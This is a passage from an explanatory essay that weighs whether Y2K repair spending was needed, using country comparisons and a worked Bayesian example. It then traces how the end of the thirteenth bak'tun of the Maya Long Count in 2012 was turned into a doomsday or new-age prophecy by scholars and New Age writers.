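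Anderson came to a similar view from inside Cambridge University's repair programme. If an electronic door system failed, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. When the university failed to replace an old central accounting system in time, staff patched it. That left several departments with faulty systems of their own, but they could run two copies, one for orders before the new year and one for orders after it. He concluded that most of the preparation had been wasted and that small business owners who did nothing were probably acting rationally. But Cambridge could have done very little only because others had done some of the work. Its expensive faulty equipment, including medical scanners, was safe partly because the manufacturers had supplied patches in time.

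Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' fear of blame, particularly of lawsuits. American juries had little sympathy for firms that ignored a known risk, and Y2K was a risk any juror could understand. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because a quiet January would look like success. Courts play a smaller part in regulating business in many countries outside the English-speaking world, and Quiggin thinks this helps explain why those countries spent less. This explanation plausibly accounts for a bias towards spending, but it does not show how much of the spending was excessive.

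### The countries and firms that did little

If the fault was as dangerous as the warnings claimed, countries that ignored it should have suffered. In January 1999 the Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* carried a forecast that half of Japan's companies would suffer a "mission-critical" failure, compared with 15 per cent of American ones. Failures on that scale did not occur. Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international banking group on Y2K, admitted in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* that she and her colleagues had expected "some significant blowouts".

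Italy is the best case for those who doubt the repairs were needed, since it was rich and full of computers. It appointed a national coordinator only in late 1998, and for several months the coordinator had no office, staff or budget. The official committee first met in February 1999. Its head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. But when the coordinator asked the main utilities about their progress, they told him, "It's been fixed." According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with the utilities and other important businesses without telling the government. Motorola, for instance, paid overtime for support staff to keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year. Italy therefore shows that a country could manage with a late and narrow effort, but it does not show that the repairs were unnecessary.

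Russia also did some repair work, though less than American officials wanted. Nextgov (2000) reported that Russia's defence ministry had skipped checking its code line by line, citing lack of time. In spring 1999 the monitoring systems at Russian and Ukrainian nuclear reactors still had the fault, as did the automatic controls at fossil-fuel power stations. American and European organisations helped local engineers to repair the essential equipment, and staff ran the fossil-fuel plants by hand.

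There is much less evidence about South Korea. The Conversation mentions it alongside Russia as a country that critics say did little, but gives no details. Anderson heard from his contacts in the late 1990s that Korean companies were doing nothing while British ones such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums on similar equipment, and he saw that they could not both be right. But that was an early impression of some firms, and it does not show what Korean organisations did in 1999. Until that is known, South Korea's quiet rollover is poor evidence for either side.

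Quiggin also says that unprepared schools and small firms had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January, though he cites no survey of them. "Few, if any" may be too strong, because the surveys from Britain and France found computer failures at a noticeable minority of private firms. However, the failures were evidently easy to tolerate or repair. This is the best support for fix on failure, though small firms mostly use other people's software and could install other people's patches.

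### Why late starters coped

Defenders of the repair work have several explanations for the quiet in these countries. One is that late starters could use the research of early starters. Engineers needed about a year of testing to find that lifts did not have the problem, so a country that began in 1999 could skip them. Another is that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power, water and gas networks, so one manufacturer's correction could reach many countries. The work also became cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center recalls 1996 estimates of $1 to $2 to repair a line of mainframe code, which were expected to rise to more than $4 by 1998. Automated tools cut the cost to a few pennies.

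Quiggin gives two answers to the argument that other countries' research protected Italy. First, that research could not have protected Italy if safety depended on inspecting huge numbers of individual devices, as the official warnings had claimed. Second, if the research was enough, Australia could have copied Italy. The first is a good argument against the claim that every device needed checking. The second works for an individual country but not for all of them, because somebody had to discover that lifts were safe. Australia could have waited for American results on lifts, but its banks could not have relied on other countries' results for their own heavily altered software.

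Many countries also did more than observers noticed, since much of the work took place in the last two months of 1999. Others set their clocks back, which put off the repair. The Senate committee and Koskinen stressed that many countries had fewer computers and still used analogue controls in their power stations and telephone exchanges. This explanation is convincing for poor countries but not for Italy, as Quiggin points out. He adds that a less advanced economy might rely more on old mainframes, which were the most likely to be faulty.

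The Center tried to adjust for the number of computers by calculating each country's spending relative to its number of automated systems. The resulting index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Because the index already accounts for the number of computers, having fewer of them cannot explain this 159-fold difference. Cheaper late repairs, differences in how countries recorded their costs, and differences in how complicated their systems were could each explain part of it. Some of the rest was probably unnecessary spending in the countries that spent most.

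Manual operation and good timing helped too. Many organisations switched equipment off for the night. According to one report, electricity consumption was a third of its normal level, so other plants could easily cover when some power equipment failed.

In January 2000 IDC used the comparison between countries to estimate that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, made up of $40 billion to $50 billion on repairs, about $20 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra New Year staff. Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* reports that IDC used a survey of 10,000 organisations in 17 countries and its own statistics on computer use. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, objected that the comparison relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. He said that complaining afterwards was like regretting a fire insurance premium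 because the house had not burned down.

Another critic, Leon Kappelman, replied in *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* that about a quarter of all computing projects deliver nothing. He calculated that a quarter of IDC's worldwide total would be almost $71 billion, so $41 billion of waste was better than usual. But $41 billion is almost certainly the top of IDC's range for the United States alone. IDC's worldwide range includes $71 billion, so by Kappelman's standard Y2K was about as wasteful as ordinary computing projects.

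### How much a quiet night can prove

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a quiet night should change the probability that the fault was dangerous. Suppose the fault was either "dangerous", meaning that a computerised country would probably have had serious disruption if it had left the fault alone, or "mild", meaning that fix on failure would have been enough. All the probabilities here are invented. Before midnight, an observer gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance.

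In a well-repaired country, let the chance of a quiet night be 90 per cent if the fault was dangerous and 98 per cent if it was mild. The chance that the fault was dangerous, given a quiet night, is then

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45 ÷ 0.94, or about 48 per cent.

The observer has learned almost nothing, because the repairs made a quiet night likely in both cases.

Suppose that in an unrepaired country with just as many computers, the chance of a quiet night was 10 per cent if the fault was dangerous and 95 per cent if it was mild. After a quiet night there, the same calculation puts the chance that the fault was dangerous at 0.05 ÷ 0.525, or about 10 per cent, so this observer should be fairly sure that it was mild.

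Italy belongs in neither group, since it looked unrepaired but may have been partly repaired. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Italy was as safe as a well-repaired country. If the fault was dangerous, the chance of a quiet night there is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 66 per cent.

| Kind of country | Chance of quiet if dangerous | Chance of quiet if mild | Chance it was dangerous, after a quiet night |
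|---|---|---|---|
| Well repaired | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Unrepaired, many computers | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Looks unrepaired, 70% chance of being protected | 66% | 97% | 40% |

Several such countries together are stronger evidence. If five of them had quiet nights for independent reasons, the chance that the fault was dangerous would fall to about 13 per cent. If the same manufacturers' patches protected all five, the reasons were not independent, and the chance is closer to 40 per cent. The argument from unprepared countries is therefore good but weaker than it first appears, and it depends heavily on finding out which countries had really done nothing.

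The example also treats the danger as the same in every system. The fault was dangerous in a bank's accounts but mild in an office door, so it makes more sense to ask separately for each kind of system whether repair was needed.

### What people could know before midnight

Quiggin thinks the evidence for repairing systems only after they failed was available by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. Much of his case depends on embedded chips, the basis for the worst predictions. In late 1998 and early 1999, the usual projection was that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, the predicted rate fell to 0.001 per cent. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion, so the early rate implied 600 million to 1.5 billion faulty chips and the later one 300,000 to 500,000.

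An example with invented costs shows how much the failure rate mattered. If checking a chip costs $50 and dealing with a failure nobody prevented costs $2,500, checking is worthwhile when more than 2 per cent of chips will fail. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, the expected loss from each unchecked chip is $75, but at 0.001 per cent it is two and a half cents. If a failure would cost $100 million, as at a chemical works, the expected loss is $1,000 even at the lower rate, so the $50 check is still worthwhile.

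The early failure rates were too high partly because minor faults could count as failures, and people too rarely asked what effect a failure would have. The British government reported that about 5 per cent of embedded systems, and 50 to 80 per cent of the more sophisticated ones, failed tests of Y2K compliance. The International Y2K Cooperation Center later explained that such failures often gave managers incorrect information but did not interrupt service.

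They could also have shared their results sooner. Britain's Medical Devices Agency said it would be "irresponsible" to set up a clearing house for information on equipment, because it could not verify all the models. Hospitals and medical schools all over the country therefore wrote separately to the same suppliers and received the same evasive letters. People could see at the time that this was wasteful.

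The figure of 0.001 per cent came too late to show that people were wrong to spend what they did in 1998. In January 1999 the consultancy withdrew its warning about chips, which is better evidence for Quiggin's date.

Quiggin's other main argument uses a Gartner Group forecast that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even if all further repair work stopped.

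The reasoning is clever, but it proves less than he claims. If three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and five or six would then be expected in 2000, still far from a collapse. A bigger problem is that the early failures would mostly have been in financial programs that look ahead, which firms had repaired first. Gartner expected failures of embedded systems to peak at the rollover itself, so a quiet 1999 was weak evidence that pumps and power stations would keep working. The argument supports easing off in late 1999, but it cannot show that the earlier repairs were unnecessary.

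Other early tests were also reassuring. Consultants had predicted trouble on 1 January 1999, on 9 September 1999, and 180, 90 and 30 days before the rollover, but all five dates passed quietly. Some of these dates were poor tests. The prediction for 9 September, for example, rested on guesses about how clerks and programmers had used rows of nines.

By November 1999 the American government had good private information from its embassies, which had been asking local utilities about their readiness and had noticed that multinational companies dependent on the same utilities were not very worried. It decided against storing large amounts of emergency equipment abroad and against evacuating its citizens. That month the U.S. Department of Commerce judged in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) that the date change would not affect total output for very long. In Australia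 the Treasury had advised that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Engineers were still not certain. At a conference in late January 2000, somebody asked Joe Weiss of America's Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people that the grid would work. He answered that his colleagues had been fairly confident but "might have missed something". Hewlett-Packard had bought 60 satellite telephones in case the ordinary ones failed. This was a cheap precaution for a company of that size, and it made sense even if nobody there believed that the network would collapse.

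### The forecast that prevents itself

If the repairs did avert a disaster, the warnings were self-defeating forecasts, which proved false because people acted on them. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* describes this as a "damned-if-you-do and damned-if-you-don't" predicament for programmers, because a failure would have been their fault, while success makes the repairs look like a waste of money.

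The Y2K warnings were successful only if systems would have failed without repair, people repaired them because of the warnings, and the repairs worked. Chrysler's test shows that some plant systems would have failed. The prediction that lifts would fail was wrong, so it was not a successful warning, however much people prepared.

What the quiet night shows also depends on what each forecaster had predicted. Koskinen had said disaster would follow if nobody did any more work, and a quiet night after a great deal of work does not contradict that. Yardeni and Yourdon knew that repairs were under way but predicted that too many would fail or come too late. They underestimated the repairs, so the quiet night does count against them. Koskinen thought that exaggerated claims about the size of the problem had misled fewer people than exaggerated claims that it could not be fixed.

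One defence of the gloomy predictions is that they made people work harder. *A Tale of Two Thousands* makes this case, arguing that without the media hype of the last six months there could have been serious social disruption. The publicity surely contributed to some late repairs. But no one has compared firms that heard more of the hype with firms that heard less, and the hype also led to sales of unnecessary equipment.

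The claim that repairs prevented disaster is too easy to defend if it fits every outcome. If January 2000 had gone badly, the warnings would have been right, and because it went well, they could be said to have worked. A warning that systems will fail unless they are repaired therefore needs a test that could prove it wrong, such as running an unrepaired copy of a system with its clock set forward, or following an unrepaired firm through the date. Both kinds of evidence exist for Y2K, and they confirm the warning for some systems and refute it for others.

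### Side benefits

There is good evidence that firms replaced a lot of old equipment. Continuum Health Partners, a New York hospital group, spent $20 million, updated 37,000 systems and disposed of 285 IBM PC AT computers, a model from the 1980s. An information chief at an oil-drilling company recalled that managers had never paid to clean up old systems until Y2K frightened them. But the evidence that these replacements were valuable comes mostly from the recollections of people whose budgets had grown.

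Some firms had planned to buy the new systems anyway, so part of the benefit was only that they got them sooner. Koskinen suggested that the new equipment had contributed to the productivity growth of the late 1990s, which is possible, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else firms were buying. But IDC found that companies were dropping other computing projects to pay for Y2K work, and some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

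Better records are a more convincing benefit. Many organisations had no reliable list of their computer systems, and the US Department of Defense did not know how many critical ones it had. Organisations needed such lists to make sensible repairs, and the lists were probably useful afterwards, though nobody has measured that benefit.

The work also produced emergency plans. The Senate committee found that many states and towns had revised theirs, and that the rollover had been a full rehearsal for emergency managers. Some people have since credited Y2K contingency plans with helping organisations in New York to recover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the evidence for this is weak. The committee's report is from February 2000, so it cannot show whether anyone used the plans after the attacks. The claim is plausible for firms that had prepared a second office or a backup telephone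 network, but crediting Y2K would require evidence that they kept those arrangements up to date and would not have had them otherwise. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had already given them a reason to plan.

### Later assessments

Governments did little to find out whether the money had been well spent. Australia's main account of its A$12 billion effort was a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits. The US President's Council produced about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities.

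Thomas, who had sold and audited Y2K work, argued in 2017 that the work had prevented serious failures, and criticised suppliers for exploiting it. A Newsday essay for the twentieth anniversary argued that experts and officials had averted a real danger. It quoted Koskinen's 2000 testimony that he did not know "a single person working on Y2K" who thought otherwise. Anderson, however, sat on Cambridge's Y2K committee and thought that most of the effort had been wasted.

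On the twenty-fifth anniversary of Y2K, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. He still thought the doubters had been right, but he accepted that programmers in large organisations had fixed many faults. He also noted that researchers had published almost no serious peer-reviewed work on how bad the problem was or whether other responses would have been better.

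In the comments below his essay, Quiggin agreed that critical systems such as those in medical laboratories were worth repairing, but he disagreed with a programmer about tax software. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems said that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients. Blood samples spoil, so a few days' failure would have meant lost tests as well as a backlog. The programmer said that software might have miscalculated capital gains tax, and that the repair was simple but meant reading millions of lines of old code, while the alternative was a mess of wrong bills and lawsuits. Quiggin replied that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly correct them afterwards. Which of them is right depends on how many bills would have been wrong and what it would have cost to correct them, and neither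 man gave a figure.

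## How a Maya calendar cycle was given an end of the world

The argument over Y2K was about how much damage a real fault would have done. The question about 2012 is whether the ancient Maya expected anything bad on the day at all, because the people who later predicted a catastrophe or a new age said they were passing on Maya knowledge. The calendar's arithmetic and the surviving inscriptions answer most of this question. Neither contains an end of the world, an idea that modern scholars added.

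### Thirteen bak'tuns

The Long Count is a running total of days. Maya scribes usually wrote a date as five numbers, each counting a unit of a different size.

| Unit | Made up of | Days |
|---|---|---|
| k'in | – | 1 |
| winal | 20 k'ins | 20 |
| tun | 18 winals | 360 |
| k'atun | 20 tuns | 7,200 |
| bak'tun | 20 k'atuns | 144,000 |

The Maya counted in twenties, so a unit normally contains twenty of the one below it. The tun contains only 18 winals, which brings it close to a year. The date 9.11.16.8.18, when a king at Tortuguero in southern Mexico dedicated a building, therefore means

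(9 × 144,000) + (11 × 7,200) + (16 × 360) + (8 × 20) + 18 = 1,381,138 days after the start.

To convert this into a European date, scholars need to know when the count started. Astronomers number days in a running total of their own, the Julian day count. The usual correlation, known by the names of Joseph Goodman, Juan Martínez and Eric Thompson, puts the start of the Long Count on day 584,283, which is 11 August 3114 BC. The end of the thirteenth bak'tun follows by addition:

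13 × 144,000 = 1,872,000

584,283 + 1,872,000 = 2,456,283

Day 2,456,283 is 21 December 2012. The same method puts the Tortuguero ceremony on 14 January 669.

The evidence for the starting day comes from colonial writers, who recorded some events in both calendars, from Maya scribes, who noted the age of the moon beside many dates, and from carbon dating of carved beams from the city of Tikal. Carbon dates are accurate only to within decades, so they can't settle a question of days. Floyd Lounsbury, an epigrapher (a specialist in inscriptions) at Yale, moved the start to day 584,285 because he thought it better fitted a table of the planet Venus in the Dresden Codex, one of the few surviving Maya books. With that start, the thirteenth bak'tun ends on 23 December 2012. In Maya Decipherment's *Q & A about 2012* (2009), the epigrapher David Stuart mentions the same two-day disagreement about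 the starting date and adds that he doesn't really care.

The count did not stop on either day, and the day after 13.0.0.0.0 was 13.0.0.0.1. By 6 December 2026, 5,098 days had passed since 13.0.0.0.0, which is 14 tuns (5,040 days), 2 winals (40 days) and 18 days, so the date was 13.0.14.2.18. Griffith Observatory (2022) compares the 2012 date to a car's odometer turning over to a string of zeros. The comparison works if the odometer is going from 12,999 to 13,000, not from 99,999 to 00,000 as many people imagined.

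There was some reason to think the Long Count would restart after 13 bak'tuns. Maya scribes wrote its starting day as 13.0.0.0.0, not 0.0.0.0.0, and the end of the next bak'tun as 1.0.0.0.0. If the count had gone back to 1 after 13 bak'tuns once, it might do so again. Goodman, who explained the Long Count in 1897, thought it consisted of "great cycles" of 13 bak'tuns each. The evidence is now against him. A number carved at Copan in Honduras includes 17 bak'tuns, which would be impossible if 13 made up the next unit. Stuart (2012) explains in *Bak'tuns and More Bak'tuns* that the count continues through 14.0.0.0.0 to 19.0.0.0.0, and that the next larger unit, the piktun, turns over on 13 October 4772. He thinks the Maya restarted the count at 13 in 3114 BC because 13 and 20 were the two most important numbers in their timekeeping.

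### Maya dates beyond 2012

The year 4772 comes from a text at Palenque, in Mexico, about the king Pakal, who came to the throne in 615. Besides the Long Count, the Maya named each day by its place in a cycle of 260 days and another of 365. The same pair of names comes round every 18,980 days, or about 52 years. The scribes started from Pakal's birth, on 9.8.9.13.0, and added a very large interval:

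9.8.9.13.0 + 10.11.10.5.8 = 1.0.0.0.0.8

The sum carries over in nearly every place, and the 1 at the front stands for a whole piktun. Gronemeyer and MacLeod (2010), in *What Could Happen in 2012*, give the date as 21 October 4772. That day has the same pair of names as the day Pakal became king, exactly 80 of the 52-year rounds earlier. The scribes probably chose this anniversary because it fell only eight days after the end of the piktun. It is hard to see why they would have looked forward to an anniversary some 2,760 years after 2012 if they expected the world to end that year. Gronemeyer and MacLeod also note that the text connects Pakal with the ends of the twelfth and fourteenth bak'tuns and skips the thirteenth.

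In May 2012, archaeologists announced that they had found astronomical tables at Xultun in Guatemala that cover spans of up to 17 bak'tuns, or about 6,700 years. The tables are further evidence that Maya astronomers did not treat 13 bak'tuns as a limit. The spans are lengths of time, not dates, so they do not show that anybody at Xultun had thought about 2012.

### The two inscriptions that name the day

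Only two known Maya inscriptions refer to the end of the thirteenth bak'tun, whereas dozens refer to the day the cycle began. Monument 6 from Tortuguero, a site since destroyed, caused most of the argument. Nearly half of its text is about a building that the ruler B'ahlam Ajaw dedicated in 669. Near the end, the scribe counts forward 3.8.3.9.2 from the dedication to 13.0.0.0.0. People who believed in a Maya prophecy for 2012 relied on the few damaged glyphs that follow.

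In April 2006 Stuart posted a quick translation to a mailing list, in which a god or group of gods called Bolon Yookte' K'uh would perhaps descend on that day. He marked the doubtful words with question marks but called the passage the "Tortuguero Prophecy", and New Age websites took it up. Stuart (2011), in *More on Tortuguero’s Monument 6 and the Prophecy that Wasn’t*, accepted part of the blame and withdrew the reading.

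Scholars disagree about the subject of the verb *utoom*, "it will happen". If the subject is what follows the verb, the damaged glyphs describe an event in 2012. Stephen Houston, another epigrapher, argued in 2008 that the subject is the date just before the verb, and that the scribe then returned to writing about the building. Stuart came to agree. In his analogy, a New Yorker carving a monument in 1950 might write that the Yankees won the World Series fifty years before the year 2000. The sentence mentions 2000 only to give the victory a grander setting.

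Gronemeyer and MacLeod think that the glyphs do describe 2012. In their translation, the thirteenth bak'tun will end and people will see a "display" of the god in a great "investiture", a ceremony in which they dress his image or someone playing him. They defended this reading in a reply beneath Stuart's article. Scribes often used the word *i*, "then", to return to the main story, and Houston had thought that one of the damaged blocks began with it. But a high-resolution photograph shows another sign, *li*, underneath, which makes *i* unlikely. The god is also missing from the long list of gods and ancestors connected with the building, so his name looks like new information.

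Stuart had already told another reader that his case depended on how such texts are put together, and that he would hold to it even if every glyph were legible. An altar from Naranjo in Guatemala gives him some support. If we read its closing passage the way Gronemeyer and MacLeod read Monument 6, a king will scatter incense about 237 years after his own time. They suggest that the ambiguity was deliberate, but a simpler explanation is that the scribe had returned to the present. But the Naranjo scribe made the return clear by repeating the date of the present ceremony, and the Tortuguero scribe did not. Stuart's reading seems somewhat more likely, though the damage to Monument 6 may prevent anyone from proving it. The dispute makes no difference to the doomsday claim, since neither side finds any destruction in the text.

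Archaeologists found the other inscription in the spring of 2012, on a stairway at La Corona in Guatemala. It commemorates a visit on 29 January 696 by the king of Calakmul, a powerful city that had lost a battle to its rival Tikal less than six months earlier. The king had celebrated the end of the thirteenth k'atun of the current bak'tun in 692, and the scribe gave him the title "13 k'atun lord". According to Stuart, the scribe then looked ahead to the day when the next larger unit, the bak'tun, would also reach 13. Stuart says this linked the defeated king to a very large cycle of time, with "no prediction involved".

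The scribe at Tortuguero probably also liked that the dates shared a day name. The number of days in thirteen bak'tuns is divisible by 260, so the day in 2012 had the same name in the 260-day cycle, 4 Ajaw, as the starting day in 3114 BC. The most recent k'atun quarter before the building's dedication had also ended on 4 Ajaw.

### How scholars supplied the catastrophe

In *A Critical History of 2012 Mythology*, the anthropologist John Hoopes traces the doomsday idea to respectable academics, beginning with the German scholar Ernst Förstemann. In a commentary on the Dresden Codex published in 1906, Förstemann interpreted its last pages as depicting a flood that destroyed the world, and used the words "apocalypse" and "the end of the world". He did not connect the flood with the thirteenth bak'tun, and it isn't clear that he thought it lay in the future.

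Sylvanus Morley, an American archaeologist, repeated the interpretation in 1915 in more dramatic terms, writing of a "final all-engulfing cataclysm". He used it again in *The Ancient Maya* (1946), which introduced Maya cosmology to general readers. Hoopes points out that Morley mixed ancient material with stories recorded after the Spanish conquest. Some of the flood legends may have come from Christian missionaries, who arrived soon after 1524, the year for which European astrologers had forecast a great flood. Yet Morley had also noticed the 17 bak'tuns at Copan and inferred that the count could go past 13.

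In 1951 the astronomer Maud Makemson was the first to connect the end of the thirteenth bak'tun with a prophecy of the end of the world, which she thought she had found in a Maya book from the colonial period. But she had mistranslated the passage, and she dated the end of the bak'tun to 1752, almost two centuries earlier.

Michael Coe linked the catastrophe to a future date in *The Maya* (1966), a textbook for students and general readers. He wrote that there was "a suggestion" that the last day of the thirteenth bak'tun would bring "Armageddon" to the world's "degenerate peoples" and destroy everything else. On this reading, he continued, the universe began in 3113 BC and would end on 24 December 2011. Those dates are about 5,123 years apart, but thirteen bak'tuns last about 5,125, so a careful reader could have noticed an error. Later editions have 23 December 2012.

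Coe's argument also depended on an Aztec belief that four earlier worlds had perished and that earthquakes would destroy the fifth. The Aztecs lived centuries after the great Maya inscriptions, but Coe supposed that the Maya had a similar belief and that each of their worlds lasted 13 bak'tuns. The archaeologist Johan Normark, commenting on Stuart's 2009 article, objected that the Aztec worlds had different lengths, all multiples of 52 years, and that he knew of no Classic Maya inscription that described four earlier worlds.

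Hoopes thinks Coe chose the word "Armageddon" to hold his readers' attention during the Cold War. This is plausible, but Hoopes offers no statement from Coe about his motives. The bigger problem was that the passage reappeared in later editions for more than four decades, and readers who copied it mostly left out the words "there is a suggestion".

### A change of consciousness

Coe's wrong date, 24 December 2011, makes it easy to see who borrowed from him. Whitesides and Hoopes (2012), in *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities*, found it in the 1975 television documentary *The Outer Space Connection*. Its narrator, Rod Serling of *The Twilight Zone*, suggested that the Maya were space travellers who might return that day. The book of the programme cited Coe as the source. Millions saw the producer's films about ancient astronauts at a time when America had only three major networks,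 and schools could get them on 16 mm film.

Frank Waters, a novelist who wrote about Native American religion, used the same date, 24 December 2011, in *Mexico Mystique* (1975) and included an astrological chart for it. He multiplied the 5,125-year cycle by the five Aztec worlds and got almost 26,000 years, about the time the Earth's axis takes to complete its slow wobble. But the cycle is Maya and the five worlds are Aztec, and Waters had no evidence that anyone in ancient Mexico had multiplied them. He was unclear about whether the coming catastrophe would be physical, but suggested that people could interpret prophecies of destruction as predictions of spiritual events.

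Graham Hancock's *Fingerprints of the Gods* (1995) later used the chart to support the claim that the Maya cycle would end with an alignment of the planets possible only once in 45,200 years. Hancock gave the end of the cycle as 23 December 2012, but the astrologer had calculated the planets' positions for a day almost a year earlier.

Terence McKenna arrived at 2012 without using the Maya calendar. In 1971 he and his brother Dennis took hallucinogenic mushrooms in the Colombian Amazon, and he said that a voice led him to a mathematical pattern in the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. The book has 64 figures of six lines each, or 384 lines. Counting each line as a day and multiplying by 64 gives a cycle of about 67 years, and multiplying by 64 again gives one of about 4,300. McKenna believed that change, or "novelty", sped up in each shorter cycle until all the cycles ended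 together.

The pattern gives the lengths of the cycles but not their end date, so McKenna had to choose one. He first chose his birthday, 16 November 1971, but nothing happened that day. He then tried other dates, including that of his mother's death and the approach of Comet Kohoutek in 1973. By 1975 he had decided that the last 67-year cycle began with the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, which put the end in November 2012. After he learned when the thirteenth bak'tun would end, he moved his date by 34 days to match it. The agreement between the *I Ching* and the Maya calendar is therefore no evidence for either, because McKenna produced it himself. Wouter Hanegraaff, a historian of esoteric religion, similarly pointed out that the theory assumed its conclusion, that we are at the end of the cycle.

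McKenna kept the date even after the mathematician Matthew Watkins showed in 1996 that the calculation contained arbitrary steps. In a 1999 radio interview, McKenna said it was nice to have 2012 to himself, since everyone else was "rushing the gun and piling onto Y2K".

He had learned the exact day, directly or indirectly, from an archaeologist's table. In 1983 Robert Sharer revised Morley's *The Ancient Maya* and extended its list of converted dates to 13.0.0.0.0, partly because he thought readers would find it interesting. Sharer used the standard correlation, which gave 21 December 2012. Lounsbury's correlation would have put the date two days off the winter solstice, making it less useful to astrologers.

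José Argüelles, an art historian, took up the date late, though a biography by his last wife suggests otherwise. Whitesides and Hoopes found that in 1975 he mentioned only the year, in one sentence at the end of a long note, and that his 1984 book *Earth Ascending* did not mention it at all. In April 1985 he heard McKenna speak about the Long Count at a gathering in Ojai, California, and he soon wrote a manuscript about it. One publisher rejected it, and another published it in 1987 as *The Mayan Factor*, months after a television series about the actress Shirley MacLaine's spiritual awakening had shown there was an audience.

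In the book Argüelles claimed that the Maya had learned about the galaxy from extraterrestrials, and that on 21 December 2012 the Earth would meet a beam of energy from the centre of the Milky Way and enter an age of peace. He also promoted 16 and 17 August 1987 as the Harmonic Convergence, when believers were to gather and meditate. He took that date from the poet Tony Shearer, who had said that Maya prophecy put the end of the world on 16 August 1987. Argüelles recast it as a spiritual beginning. The world did not end in 1987, and the "galactic ambassadors" he promised for 1992 and 1993 did not arrive, but neither failure stopped people from believing the 2012 prediction.

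The two men disagreed about technology. Argüelles thought it had cut people off from nature and that they would have to give up much of it after 2012. McKenna thought it would let humanity escape its limits, and in 1985 he dismissed hydrogen bombs as part of a "narrow neck" that any species must pass through on its way to the stars. Both expected an enormous change, but neither mainly meant to frighten people.

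### What Maya scholars and Maya people said

Stuart published his answers in October 2009, shortly before the disaster film *2012* was released. He wrote that the ancient Maya had said "very little, if anything" about the date, and blamed the doomsday idea on "New Age hacks and, now, Hollywood producers". He traced it largely to Waters, but Waters took his cycle and its closing date from Coe, so the evidence better fits Hoopes's account, in which academic speculation came first. Coe told Hoopes that he had only recently heard of Waters's book, which may help explain why specialists were so slow to respond.

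Other scholars treated the episode as part of modern religion. Robert Sitler introduced the term "2012 phenomenon" in a 2006 paper whose subtitle described it as the "New Age appropriation" of a Maya calendar, but Hoopes says Sitler himself later wrote from a New Age perspective. Anthony Aveni, who studies ancient astronomy, argued in *The End of Time* (2009) that the predictions came from American ideas about secret wisdom and a coming new age. The Royal Ontario Museum titled its account of one of his lectures after a question a Maya friend had asked him, *What is it with you gringos and 2012?*

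Rob Bast, a reader of Stuart's blog, conceded in a reply beneath the answers that the Maya had predicted nothing bad for 2012. But he argued that in Maya and Aztec myth, earlier ages had ended with humankind wiped out, and that people who feared 2012 were only extrapolating. This is a better argument than the claim that the Maya left a prophecy, because the myths do exist. The *Popol Vuh*, a colonial-era collection of Maya stories from highland Guatemala, describes three failed worlds before our own. But the extrapolation works only if each world lasts 13 bak'tuns, and evidence from Palenque indicates that the Maya expected the present one to last well past that. Even if the Maya had believed in a 2012 doomsday, that would have been no reason to think one was coming.

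In Guatemala, Martín Sacalxot of the national human rights ombudsman's office said that the end of the calendar had nothing to do with the end of the world or with the year 2012. Ricardo Cajas, who led a coalition of indigenous organisations, also rejected the idea that humanity would end, but said that the new cycle "supposes changes in human consciousness". That sounds much like Waters or Argüelles. The similarity may be a coincidence or an example of what scholars of religion call the "pizza effect", named after the theory that modern pizza developed in America and Italians later adopted it as their own tradition. Whitesides and Hoopes say that a small minority of Maya, including the spiritual teachers Hunbatz Men and Alejandro Cirilo Pérez Oxlaj, accepted the 2012 prophecies as ancestral.

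The ancestral claim is doubtful because the Maya had stopped using the Long Count well before the Spanish conquest. Some communities in Guatemala and Mexico still keep the 260-day calendar, but it does not include bak'tuns, so 2012 has no special place in it. Stuart therefore thought that Maya people who spoke of 2012 had probably got the idea from the media or New Age writers.

One reader, E. J. Albright, disagreed with him. Albright had made a radio documentary about the Maya of Felipe Carrillo Puerto, a town in Mexico, and reported a strong folk tradition there that the world would end, which did not seem to be a "gringo invention". Albright may be right about the tradition, since people can expect the end of the world without the Long Count. But interviews from a few years before 2012 cannot show that anyone there had linked the tradition to that year before outsiders did.

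## How the 2012 fear spread and whom it reached

In 1987 most people who had heard of 21 December 2012 were looking forward to it, because José Argüelles had promised an age of peace. By about 2008 children were asking astronomers whether they would die that day. Kristine Larsen, who teaches physics at Central Connecticut State University, recalls in *Cosmophobia* (2013) that school groups asked her this at the university's planetarium. Groups in earlier years had wanted to know what happens to someone who falls into a black hole.

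The hopeful version survived alongside the frightening one. Whitesides and Hoopes call them the "poetic" and "literal" branches of 2012 prophecy. Followers of the first expected a change of consciousness, while followers of the second expected earthquakes, solar flares or a collision with another planet. *The end is nigh start blogging* (2012), a post on the anthropologists' blog Savage Minds, divides believers in much the same way and guesses that few seriously expected destruction.

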